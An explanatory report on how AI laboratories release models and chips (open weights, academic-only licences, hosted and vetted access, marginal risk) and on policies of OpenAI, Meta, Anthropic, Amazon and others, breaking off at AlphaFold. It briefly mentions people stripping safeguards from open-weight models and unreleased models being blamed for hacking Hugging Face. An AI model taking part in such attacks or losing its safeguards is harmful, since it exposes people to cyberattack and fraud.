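# Open or academic-only: choosing who may use AI models and AI hardware

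## What can be released, to whom, and on what terms

A laboratory releases an AI model or chip it has built when it lets outsiders have it or use it. It may publish everything, so that anyone can copy and alter the work. It may limit access to people at universities and similar non-commercial institutions, which is called academic-only access. It may also keep the work in-house. Companies, universities and public institutes all make this decision anew for each model or chip, since terms that suited a weak model may not suit a strong one.

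A laboratory can release each part of a model or chip separately, to different people and on different conditions, so its options go beyond open and academic-only release.

### The parts of a model

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mainly of code, training data and weights.

Training code turns data into a model. Anyone who has it can see how the laboratory worked and, with enough computing power, repeat the method on other data. Inference code only runs a finished model, so it is of little use without the weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that outsiders mostly cannot run code that depends on software libraries the laboratory keeps private.

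Training data is the text, images or other material the model learned from. A recipient can search it for errors, private information or leaked test questions, and can train a new model on it. Laboratories often hold it back to protect privacy or a competitive advantage.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. They are also the expensive part. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, and a recipient gets the result of that spending by downloading the weights. A chatbot's user normally sees only the text the model produces, but someone with the weights can also see the odds the model gives to every possible next piece of text. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines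 an open-weight model as one that outsiders can run to obtain these odds, known as the full probability distribution.

Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to change what it does. They can also store the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper machines, remove some of the weights, or merge several models into one. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted in a 2024 report that such changes take far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch.

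Someone who can download a model may still be unable to run it. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from 2024, took at least eight high-end Nvidia processors, which cost about $200,000 without the servers. Many university groups do not have that hardware.

### The parts of a chip

The parts of hardware that can be released differ from those of a model. The most abstract is the instruction set, the published list of commands a processor understands. A recipient can write software for any processor that follows this standard, or design a new processor that runs the same software. The standard doesn't include a chip design, so the recipient has to do that engineering. RISC-V, which anyone may implement without paying a licence fee, is the best-known open example.

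Design files describe a chip's circuits. An engineer who has them can study the chip, change it and pay a factory to make it, though manufacture is slow and costly. Programming tools are the software that makes a chip usable. Compilers translate programs into the chip's commands, and simulators imitate the chip on an ordinary computer so that people can write programs for it before they have the chip itself.

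Someone who has a physical chip can measure its speed and energy use directly and build it into a device such as a robot. Someone with remote access sends jobs to a machine on the provider's premises and gets the results back. The provider can log the jobs and close the account.

Design files and tools copy as easily as weights do. Chips do not, and a laboratory that lends one can ask for it back.

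### From in-house use to open source

In-house use is the most restrictive option. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased research version of its model Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep all future top models internal. Keeping a model internal would limit who can misuse it, but the model itself would still be dangerous. Mills also attributed a hack of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, to unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

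Under hosted access, outsiders use a model that stays on the provider's premises, where the provider can monitor their use and stop it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish several grades of hosted access. Some users get only an app. Others get an API, which lets their own programs send requests to the model. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API without giving them the weights.

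A host can also apply different safeguards to different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users. Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026) explains that Mythos lacks those safeguards. Mythos is available only to authorised organisations, which must apply and show that they do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research. This is managed access, in which the provider admits only users who meet stated criteria and sets stricter criteria for riskier tools.

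A gated download releases the files only after the recipient completes a required step, which can be very simple. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) explains that the download page for the Swiss model family Apertus records each user's assent to an acceptable-use policy. The developers license the weights and code under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits commercial use and redistribution, so a second person can lawfully get a copy from the first without going through the download page. Other gates check identity or employer.

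An open-weight release lets anyone download the model's weights. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its flagship model on Hugging Face (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "3T-class", or roughly three trillion parameters, which is about seven times the size of the Llama model that needed $200,000 of processors.

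A fully open-source release makes the most material public. On 30 November 2026 Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, announced Olmicro, a set of five small language models. It is releasing them with their code, training logs, evaluation results and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. A researcher can go back to a checkpoint, change the training recipe and see the effect.

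The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, also publishes an Open Source AI Definition. This definition requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must therefore supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. News reports often use "open source" more loosely, for any model that can be downloaded.

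The definition requires information about the training data, but not always the data itself. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that this remains contested, and reserves the label "fully open source" for releases that include the data. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) also counts training data as part of open source, and places Nvidia's Nemotron models in between because Nvidia publishes much but not all of their data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none met even the definition's looser requirement to provide information about the data.

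Meta's licences for its Llama models impose restrictive conditions, which is one reason Bengio and colleagues do not class the models as open source. It is also unclear how far ordinary open source licences can govern weights, because weights are produced from data and computation rather than written as source code, as *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) observes.

### Three kinds of academic-only access

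A laboratory that announces a release "for academic use" may mean any of three things.

A developer may put a model's files on a public page under a non-commercial licence. Anyone can then download them, but the licence limits how they may use them. The developer may instead give the files only to people who can show an academic affiliation, which is close to what Google DeepMind did with the weights of AlphaFold 3, its model of how proteins and other molecules fit together. Or it may keep the model or machine on its own premises and let approved projects use it remotely, as Intel has done with Loihi, a research chip loosely modelled on the brain.

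These arrangements shut out different people. The table assumes a typical version of each.

| Who wants access | Non-commercial licence, public download | Download for academic affiliates only | Remote use by approved projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researcher doing basic science | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the project passes review |
| Independent researcher with no institution | Yes | No | Only if the programme takes individuals |
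| Company scientist developing a product | Can get the files, but may not use them for this | No | Only if the programme takes companies |
| University researcher under contract to a company | Can get the files, but the contract work may breach the licence | Yes, unless further terms forbid the contract work | Depends on the project |
| Someone who means to ignore the terms | Can get the files | Needs a false identity or someone else's copy | Needs approval, and the provider can end the session |

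A non-commercial licence does little to stop anyone except companies that obey the law. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it. An affiliation check excludes independent researchers, who may be harmless, and admits everyone with a university post, including the few who are not harmless. Only remote use lets the laboratory see what people do, but it also takes the most work, because someone has to read the applications and keep the machine running.

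All three also differ from research-only access, which depends on purpose and can include scientists in companies and government.

### Dual use and marginal risk

A tool is dual-use if it serves both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or a thief exploit them. Most capable general-purpose models are dual-use to some degree, so a laboratory can't decide what to do from the label alone and also needs to know how much harm the release would add.

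Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that posed by existing tools. NTIA built its 2024 report around this idea. President Trump has since rescinded the Biden executive order that called for the report, but the method does not depend on the order. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be greater when the model's weights are public than when the same kind of model is closed. It must exceed the risk from smaller models and from other technology, such as search engines. It must also go beyond what weights already in circulation make possible.

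The effect of releasing a model's weights depends largely on whether a substitute exists, meaning another way to get about the same capability, such as a rival's release, a copy or a theft. For example, if a model can explain a hazardous laboratory technique, releasing its weights adds almost nothing to what people can already learn when a textbook explains it just as well, but adds a good deal when the only other sources are hosted models that refuse to answer.

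The method has known weaknesses. NTIA warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another. Bengio and colleagues add that small increases in risk can build up over successive releases. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 5 per cent over the one before, each increase might look tolerable, but the total risk would rise by about 63 per cent. As NTIA also noted, researchers mostly study models that are already out, so proof that a model was too dangerous to release may appear only after its release. Laboratories try to avoid this problem by testing models beforehand.

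### Why a release cannot be undone

A laboratory can ask Hugging Face to take down weights it has published, which will stop many casual users, but it cannot remove the copies people have already made. Mistral, a French company, distributed one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another and no single party controls distribution. NTIA thought legal demands would work somewhat better against very large models, because those usually run in commercial data centres that authorities can find.

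A provider that discovers a flaw in a hosted model can fix it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

A laboratory can loosen restrictions over time. It can begin with a few outside testers, widen access in stages, and publish the weights a year later if nothing has gone wrong. It can also narrow or widen hosted access. Gangwar recalls that government directives led to the withdrawal of earlier Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic has since released new versions of both. A laboratory that is unsure therefore has some reason to start with the narrower option.

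That reason has limits, because research that nobody could do during the delay may stay undone, and a rival may release something similar in the meantime. A restriction can also fail if someone steals the model weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but they report research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

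### The argument for openness and the argument for restriction

Supporters of openness argue that outsiders cannot check or build on what they cannot examine. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) maintains that researchers need the data, code and checkpoints behind a model to test a developer's claims about safety. It cites a study in which Arb Research and several universities used the training data and checkpoints of Ai2's Olmo 3 model to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can make models appear to improve more than they have. Openness also spreads the benefits of AI. Bengio and colleagues point out that groups who could never afford to train a large model can adapt an open one to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and run it on their own devices without sending private data to anyone. Ai2 argues that if such releases stopped, a small number of companies would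 decide much of the field's technical direction.

People who favour restriction argue that developers lose control of a model once others can download it. A developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, investigate abuse, cut off a user, improve the safeguards or shut the model down, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that the developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Someone else can then remove the safeguards, connect the model to other software so that it acts on its own, and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge. Most users would never try this, but Bengio and colleagues worry about the few with a strong motive, and find safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through ordinary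 fine-tuning, a change that standard tests often miss. The MAIAM proposal applies the argument only to the most capable models, and would leave weaker ones open to keep the benefits that advocates of openness describe.

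## How laboratories have set their release policies

Developers have acted on both arguments since at least 2019, and several have changed their policies. As of December 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba withhold the weights of their strongest language models and publish those of weaker ones. Anthropic publishes no weights. Amazon, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai let anyone download large, recent models. None of these companies reserves a current language model for academics, though some developers of scientific models still limit free use to non-commercial research.

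### GPT-2 in 2019 and OPT-175B in 2022

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version with 124 million because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Before the full release, outside researchers working with OpenAI studied how credible readers found GPT-2's text and whether extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda.

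Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own copy of the full-size model in August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. They put the cost of training it at about $50,000. When OpenAI released the original in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. That doesn't settle whether the caution was justified, since misuse may have been rare because of the delay or because GPT-2 wrote too poorly to be worth misusing.

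OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, and in 2020 began offering access through an API instead. OpenAI said in its announcement that selling access would help pay for research, that few organisations could run such a large model themselves, and that it could respond to misuse more easily if the model stayed on its own machines.

In May 2022 Meta announced OPT-175B, its answer to GPT-3 and a model of about the same size. Anyone could download the smaller models in the series, but researchers had to request access to the largest. Meta considered applicants from universities, government, civil society and company research laboratories, so access was restricted to research but not to academia. The licence forbade commercial use, which Meta justified partly as a way to prevent misuse. Meta also published the code and the engineers' logbook of crashes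 and restarts during training, so that outsiders could see how such a model is made.

Two months later BigScience, an international research project coordinated by Hugging Face, published BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that anyone could download subject to rules on use. Anyone Meta turned away could then get a model of similar size elsewhere, so the application process did little to restrict access to such models. Meta again required applications for the first LLaMA model in early 2023, but dropped the requirement for Llama 2 that July.

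### The policies in force in late 2026

The table lists the main terms for each developer. The two recurring licences, Apache 2.0 and the MIT licence, are similarly permissive. The MIT licence is very short, and its main condition is that copies include its text.

| Developer | What it releases | To whom | Licence limits | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weights of gpt-oss (2025); GPT-6 Astra models hosted | Anyone can download gpt-oss; customers use the hosted models | Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss | Developers and companies can customise gpt-oss |
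| Anthropic | No weights; Claude models hosted | Fable: all users; Mythos: authorised organisations | Terms of the hosted service | Limits misuse in cybersecurity and biology |
| Google | Weights of Gemma; Gemini hosted | Anyone can download Gemma; customers use Gemini | Apache 2.0 since Gemma 4 | Developers and researchers can build on Gemma |
| Meta | Weights of Glimmer and Muse Spark Open; Muse Wonder kept closed | Anyone can download the open models | Apache 2.0 for Glimmer; "limited commercial terms" for Muse Spark Open | People can run models anywhere; security and performance for keeping Wonder closed |
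| Amazon | Weights of Ergo | Anyone | Larger companies need a contract to sell hosted access; use policy applies | Customers control their own AI |
| Mistral | Weights of Large 4 | Anyone | Free except for sellers of model hosting | Customers can host it themselves; European independence |
| DeepSeek | Weights of its main models | Anyone | MIT | Attracts talent and earns respect |
| Moonshot AI | Weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone | For Kimi K2 (2025), very large products had to display its name | Helps research and applications (given for K2) |
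| Z.ai | Weights of GLM 5.3 | Anyone | MIT for GLM-5, earlier in 2026 | Advances research (given for GLM-4.5) |
| Alibaba | Weights of many Qwen models; Qwen4-Max kept closed | Anyone can download the open models | Apache 2.0 for the Qwen3 open models | Makes Qwen a common platform |
| Apertus (Swiss public institutions) | Weights, data, code and training recipes | Anyone who accepts the use policy | Apache 2.0 | Reduces dependence on a few providers |
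| EvolutionaryScale | Weights of the small ESM3 protein model (2024); larger versions hosted | Anyone can download the small version | Non-commercial use only for the small version | Supports open science |
| Arc Institute | Weights, data and code of Evo 2, a DNA model | Anyone | Apache 2.0 | Speeds up biological research |

Several companies that publish weights have written their own licences, and the terms matter more to a business than the word "open". Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026 under a licence that lets people use, alter, redistribute and sell the model (Cornelißen, 2026, *Amazon Ergo*). But a company that offers Ergo to others through an API needs a separate contract once its revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. The threshold counts the whole corporate group's revenue, including revenue unrelated to Ergo. A bank with billions in revenue could therefore run Ergo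 for its own staff without paying Amazon a licence fee. A software company with $50 million in revenue would have to negotiate a contract before selling API access, even if it expected to earn only $10,000 from it.

Mistral adopted a similar rule for Large 4. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, describes its licence as a modified MIT licence that restricts users only if they sell model hosting. Meta has been less specific. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions "limited commercial terms" under which many developers pay nothing.

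A model with a free licence still costs money to run. Cornelißen reports that the smallest official version of Ergo takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight current data-centre processors, depending on the type. Meta designed Muse Spark Open to run on less hardware. The model has 816 billion parameters but uses 42 billion of them for each piece of text, and Meta has run it on two high-end Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each.

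### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

Hosting a model brings in revenue and lets the developer watch for misuse. OpenAI named both advantages in 2020. Hosting still offers both, and a company that cared only about profit might well choose it too, so a company's choice to host is little evidence of which advantage mattered more to it.

A restriction that costs a company money is better evidence of a safety motive than hosting is, although a reputation for caution also has commercial value. Anthropic refuses Mythos, its less guarded model, to some customers who would presumably pay for it. In April 2026 it also held back an earlier Mythos model from general sale and gave it to selected defenders under Project Glasswing.

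The hosting clauses of Amazon and Mistral are commercial. They restrict companies that would compete with the developer's own hosted service, but not someone who runs a private copy to break into computers. The safety terms in Ergo's licence are in its use policy, which forbids fraud, attacks on other people's systems and deliberate removal of the model's safeguards. According to Cornelißen, versions with the safeguards removed were already circulating on Hugging Face the day after release. Anyone who uses them breaks the licence, but Amazon cannot disable them.

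Amazon (2026) says it released Ergo because customers want to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. This is plausible, since Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, had told Fortune (2026) in July that companies worried about their AI bills were moving to cheaper open models. Amazon also has services to sell to those customers, because it rents out computers and offers Ergo as a hosted service. It optimised the model for its own chips, according to a TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Many users who find Ergo too big for their own machines will probably run it on Amazon's.

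Cloud companies can profit in the same way from models they did not make. When OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Amazon, Microsoft and Google offered it to their cloud customers within days (AWSInsider, 2025). The laboratory that trains an open-weight model pays for the training, but other companies can also earn revenue from hosting it, which helps explain why Amazon and Mistral wrote clauses to keep some of that revenue.

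The Chinese developers have given both scientific and commercial reasons. Z.ai's 2025 paper on GLM-4.5 described the model's release as a way to advance research on reasoning and on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 the same year gave a similar reason. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that a closed model gives only a temporary lead over competitors, and that publishing work earns a company respect and attracts talented people. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company wanted Qwen to play a role like that of Android, the phone operating system that Google gives away and other companies build on. This is a commercial strategy, because a company whose free product becomes the standard can sell services around it.

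Some companies take safety measures before publishing weights. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and tested it against the company's own framework for severe risks, and Moonshot AI removed cyberattack material from the data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mistral's *Model weights* explains that the company did not tune many of its earlier open models for safety because it wanted users to test and refine moderation for their own purposes. A hospital and a novelist might reasonably want different filters, but this policy leaves safeguards to users who may not add them.

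### Meta's changes of policy

Meta has changed its policy more often than any other large developer. After the restricted releases of 2022 and early 2023, it let most businesses use Llama 2 for free. Only companies whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for a licence, which affected a few of Meta's largest rivals. When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued in his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that open models would be safer because many people could examine them. He also argued that Meta could afford to give models away because, unlike its closed competitors, it did not rely on selling access to them for its income.

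A year later Zuckerberg was more guarded, writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, without publishing the weights. It has since released part of the family openly. In August it published Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark, under Apache 2.0. On 15 October it published Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2 of the model that Meta had kept closed in the spring. Chen (2026) calls this a reversal in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*.

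The reversal was partial, because three days earlier Meta had introduced a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, and kept its weights private. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's AI laboratory, cited security and performance as the reasons Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology. "Security" is at least partly a safety reason. "Performance" is less clear, and could refer to the quality of a service that Meta runs itself or to keeping an advantage over rivals.

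One premise of the 2024 essay has also changed, because Meta now offers developers an API to its Muse models. Giving away its best model would undercut that service, so Meta has a commercial reason to keep the model closed that it did not have in 2024. This doesn't prove that the safety reason is insincere. Kitson also notes that Meta now keeps its most powerful models secret, although Zuckerberg had recently suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors did so.

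National rivalry is another consideration. Wang expects open models to dominate and wants their development to stay centred in the United States. Wang also expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes this, though someone worried mainly about dangerous capabilities might see foreign adoption as a drawback. Kitson also connects the release to the European Union's AI Act, which exempts some open-source models from documentation duties. That incentive may be weak here, because a licence with commercial limits may not qualify for the exemption.

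### OpenAI, Mistral, Amazon and Alibaba

OpenAI went more than five years without publishing the weights of a language model. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. He said this less than two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched some of OpenAI's best work at the time. EMARKETER's *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with new open-weight models* presents gpt-oss, OpenAI's later open-weight release, as a move to compete with Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. OpenAI postponed the release that summer to run more safety tests because, Altman explained, it could not take weights back once they were out. The company kept its leading models closed throughout. Competition seems to have led OpenAI to publish gpt-oss, though safety concerns affected the timing.

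Mistral has changed its licence for successive flagship models. In July 2024 it released the weights of Large 2 for research and non-commercial use only. Businesses could buy a commercial licence or, as Willison pointed out in *Mistral Large 2*, use the model through Mistral's paid API. This let Mistral charge businesses while researchers used the weights for free. In December 2025 Mistral (2025) published Large 3, its strongest model until then, under Apache 2.0, which gave up that source of income. Ten months later, Large 4's hosting clause restored part of it. Mistral cannot apply the newer terms to Large 3, because Apache 2.0 grants permission irrevocably to anyone who complies with it. A business that dislikes Large 4's terms can therefore stay with Large 3.

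Mistral also released Large 4 in stages. It opened a hosted preview on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. It released them on 29 October, after using the 23 days to improve the model with customers' feedback. OpenAI had given no such date for GPT-2 in February 2019 because it wanted to see first whether people misused the smaller versions. Promising a date gives customers certainty, but makes it awkward for a laboratory to halt the release if a test in the final week goes badly.

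Mistral links the release of Large 4 to "sovereign AI", its term for an organisation or country being able to run a model without depending on a foreign provider. European governments and companies are an obvious market, so Mistral's political and commercial reasons coincide. The same is true of Amazon, which offers American customers an alternative to Chinese open models.

Amazon changed its release policy the most abruptly. In December 2025, it introduced four models in its Nova family and Nova Forge, an "open training" service that let companies add their own data early in a model's training (Amazon, 2025). This gave customers more influence over the model, but Amazon did not release any weights to the public. A year later, it released Ergo, the first model developed inside Amazon that anyone could download.

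Alibaba now keeps some of its models closed but remains one of the largest suppliers of open weights. In April 2025 it published the Qwen3 models, with up to 235 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0. That September it launched Qwen3-Max, a stronger model, as a hosted service only. It launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026, also as a hosted service only. Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) that Alibaba claimed the model's performance rivalled that of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Researchers can still study and adapt the open Qwen models, but they cannot assume that their findings hold for the model Alibaba considers its best.

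Since February 2024, Google has released the weights of its small Gemma models while offering Gemini as a hosted service. The first Gemma licence prohibited certain uses and let Google restrict anyone who broke those rules. Google loosened the terms in April 2026 by adopting Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4.

### How much the closed models hold back

These histories suggest that several companies follow an unstated rule of publishing a model once they have a better one to sell. Meta published Muse Spark Open three days after it introduced Muse Wonder. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba also publish models weaker than the ones they host. The rule serves both safety and profit. A weaker model usually adds less risk, especially when rivals have already published something as good, and it takes fewer customers away from the hosted service.

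Moonshot AI and Mistral published their flagship models within weeks of launch. Neither company had the strongest model in the world, so they had less to lose by publishing than OpenAI or Anthropic would have.

In Amazon's comparison of Ergo with other models, the gap between open and closed models varied widely by test. On DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9 per cent of tasks, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, solved 75.2 per cent. On Amazon's private test of very long tasks, Fable scored 72.6 and Ergo, the best open-weight model, scored 20.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model of the previous generation, scored 7.3.

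Amazon ran most of these tests itself and had an interest in making Ergo look good, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate its closed rivals' lead. If the results are about right, a closed policy currently withholds little capability on ordinary programming tasks but a great deal on long tasks that a model must do alone. A developer deciding whether to publish a model would therefore need to compare it with published ones on the particular abilities that worry it, since it would learn little from a single average score.

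### Apertus and the training data

Companies that publish weights usually keep their training data private. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* records that Mistral provided no information about the data used for the model's initial training or fine-tuning, although the model's licence was as permissive as that of Apertus. Readers therefore have no list to check if they want to know whether Large 3 was trained on a particular benchmark or private document.

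ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre lead the Apertus project. Its *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) defines full openness as publishing a model's weights, data, code, training recipes and values. The values are set out in a charter for how the model should behave, which the team used in training and published with the models. Anyone can download the training datasets or check them against a public list.

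The team could publish its training data because it had restricted what it collected. It used only openly available data, left out material under restrictive licences and honoured website owners' requests not to copy their pages. It applied those requests retroactively, removing pages that had been lawfully copied years earlier if their owners had since objected. A company that trained on whatever it could find would have more difficulty publishing its data, because it might not have the right to distribute the material or might invite lawsuits by revealing it. A laboratory that wants to release its data therefore has to decide to do so before training begins.

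The project is open for political as well as scientific reasons. Xu and colleagues regard language models as infrastructure and want public institutions to provide an alternative to dependence on a few companies. Universities can pursue that aim because they don't have to recover the cost of training from customers. However, this approach sacrifices some capability. The larger Apertus 1.5 model has 70 billion parameters, compared with Ergo's 1.1 trillion, and the team acknowledges that fully open models still trail models released with only their weights.

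Besides recording assent to the use policy, the download gate described earlier lets the team send updates to people who run the model, which a developer with no record of its users could not do. These updates would presumably include a warning if someone found a serious flaw.

### Where academic-only access survives

Academic-only access has nearly disappeared from general language models. The closest recent equivalents are non-commercial licences, which restrict what a model may be used for rather than who may use it. Mistral used one for Large 2, and Cohere used one for the weights of Command A in 2025.

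Competition is probably the main reason laboratories have moved away from academic-only licences. A university group that dislikes a developer's conditions can download Apertus or a Qwen model instead, and neither requires an academic address. A restricted licence also drives away businesses that might have paid for hosting or support. Laboratories that still want to restrict a powerful model now tend to host it themselves and vet the users, as Anthropic does with Mythos. A company doing biomedical work can apply for access to Mythos, but a university affiliation alone is not enough.

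Developers of scientific models still use non-commercial terms. EvolutionaryScale, founded by former Meta researchers, released ESM3 in June 2024. The model learns from the sequences, shapes and functions of proteins and can propose new proteins to match a request. The company published the weights of the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, for non-commercial use and offered the 7-billion and 98-billion-parameter versions through a hosted service. The ESM3 paper's best-known result, a fluorescent protein unlike any found in nature, came from a larger version, so researchers who had only the downloaded weights could not fully reproduce it.

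The split suited EvolutionaryScale because drug companies are the most likely buyers of a protein model, and a non-commercial licence separates them fairly cleanly from university biologists. Chatbot users can't be divided this way, because one person may use a chatbot for both research and paid work. Google DeepMind, whose sister company Isomorphic Labs designs drugs, also limited the AlphaFold 3 weights to academic use.

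Risk alone can't explain these choices, because another powerful biological model is fully open. The Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, released Evo 2 in February 2025 with its weights, training code and data, and lets companies use it too. Evo 2 has up to 40 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and related genetic code, leaving out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. The institute, which had taken this precaution and had no drug business to protect, let anyone download the model.

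## Two academic-only releases and what became of them

Meta and Google DeepMind each tried to limit a powerful model largely to researchers, Meta with its first LLaMA language model in February 2023 and Google DeepMind with AlphaFold 3 in 2024. Neither restriction lasted long. Someone leaked LLaMA's weights a week after Meta announced the model, and other groups built models similar to AlphaFold 3 from its published method and public data.

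### LLaMA in 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presents the smaller sizes as a way to help researchers who lacked the computers to study large models. Meta kept the main terms it had set for OPT-175B the year before. It considered applications individually from the same kinds of organisation, including company research laboratories, and ruled out commercial use.

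Many people outside research wanted LLaMA because it was very good for its size. Guillaume Lample, one of its developers and later a co-founder of Mistral, announced on Twitter that the version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on most benchmarks. In the same post, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *New Facebook/Meta LLMs* (2023), he called the weights "open and available", although people had to apply for them.

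On Friday 3 March someone posted a BitTorrent link to the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and someone asked Meta to add it to LLaMA's official page on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

Copies soon appeared on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Those requests could not remove the copies on BitTorrent users' computers. Meta told reporters that some people had tried to bypass the approval process, but defended its release strategy as balancing responsibility and openness.

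The licence still restrained people who wanted to obey it. Researchers at Stanford fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca, but held back its weights while they discussed a release with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* pointed out that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers kept to the rules. Hobbyists did not wait, and a week after the leak the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran the smaller versions of LLaMA on an ordinary laptop.

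In June the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta should have known the model would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering an API instead. They also complained that LLaMA had few safeguards. ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son in need of money, but LLaMA wrote it. The senators accepted that some tests are easier for outside researchers to run on a full copy of a model than on a closed one.

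Three months after the leak, the senators could cite only minor misuse of LLaMA. People had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. This is weak evidence that the leak was harmless, because three months is a short time and fraud victims can rarely tell which model wrote a message.

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 and allowed nearly all companies to use it commercially. It pointed to more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model, and argued that a larger community of developers would find and fix problems faster. Meta did not present the change as a response to the leak, but by then the old terms mainly excluded law-abiding businesses, which Meta had reason to want as users. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. Meta might therefore have dropped the restriction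 without a leak, though the leak made that easier.

LLaMA would also have had close substitutes within months even without the leak. Meta had described how it trained the model and used only publicly available data. In April 2023 the company Together and several research groups published RedPajama, a reconstruction of that training data. Researchers at Berkeley used it to train OpenLLaMA, which they released under Apache 2.0 that summer.

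Meta's vetting could therefore have kept LLaMA's weights private only if every approved recipient had guarded them, and each additional approval made a careless or defiant recipient more likely. A laboratory that needs to prevent any public copies has to keep the weights on its own machines, which was the alternative the senators asked about.

### AlphaFold 3 and the scientists' letter

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding this shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind announced in 2020, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. The company published the model's code and weights, at first for non-commercial use and later for companies too.

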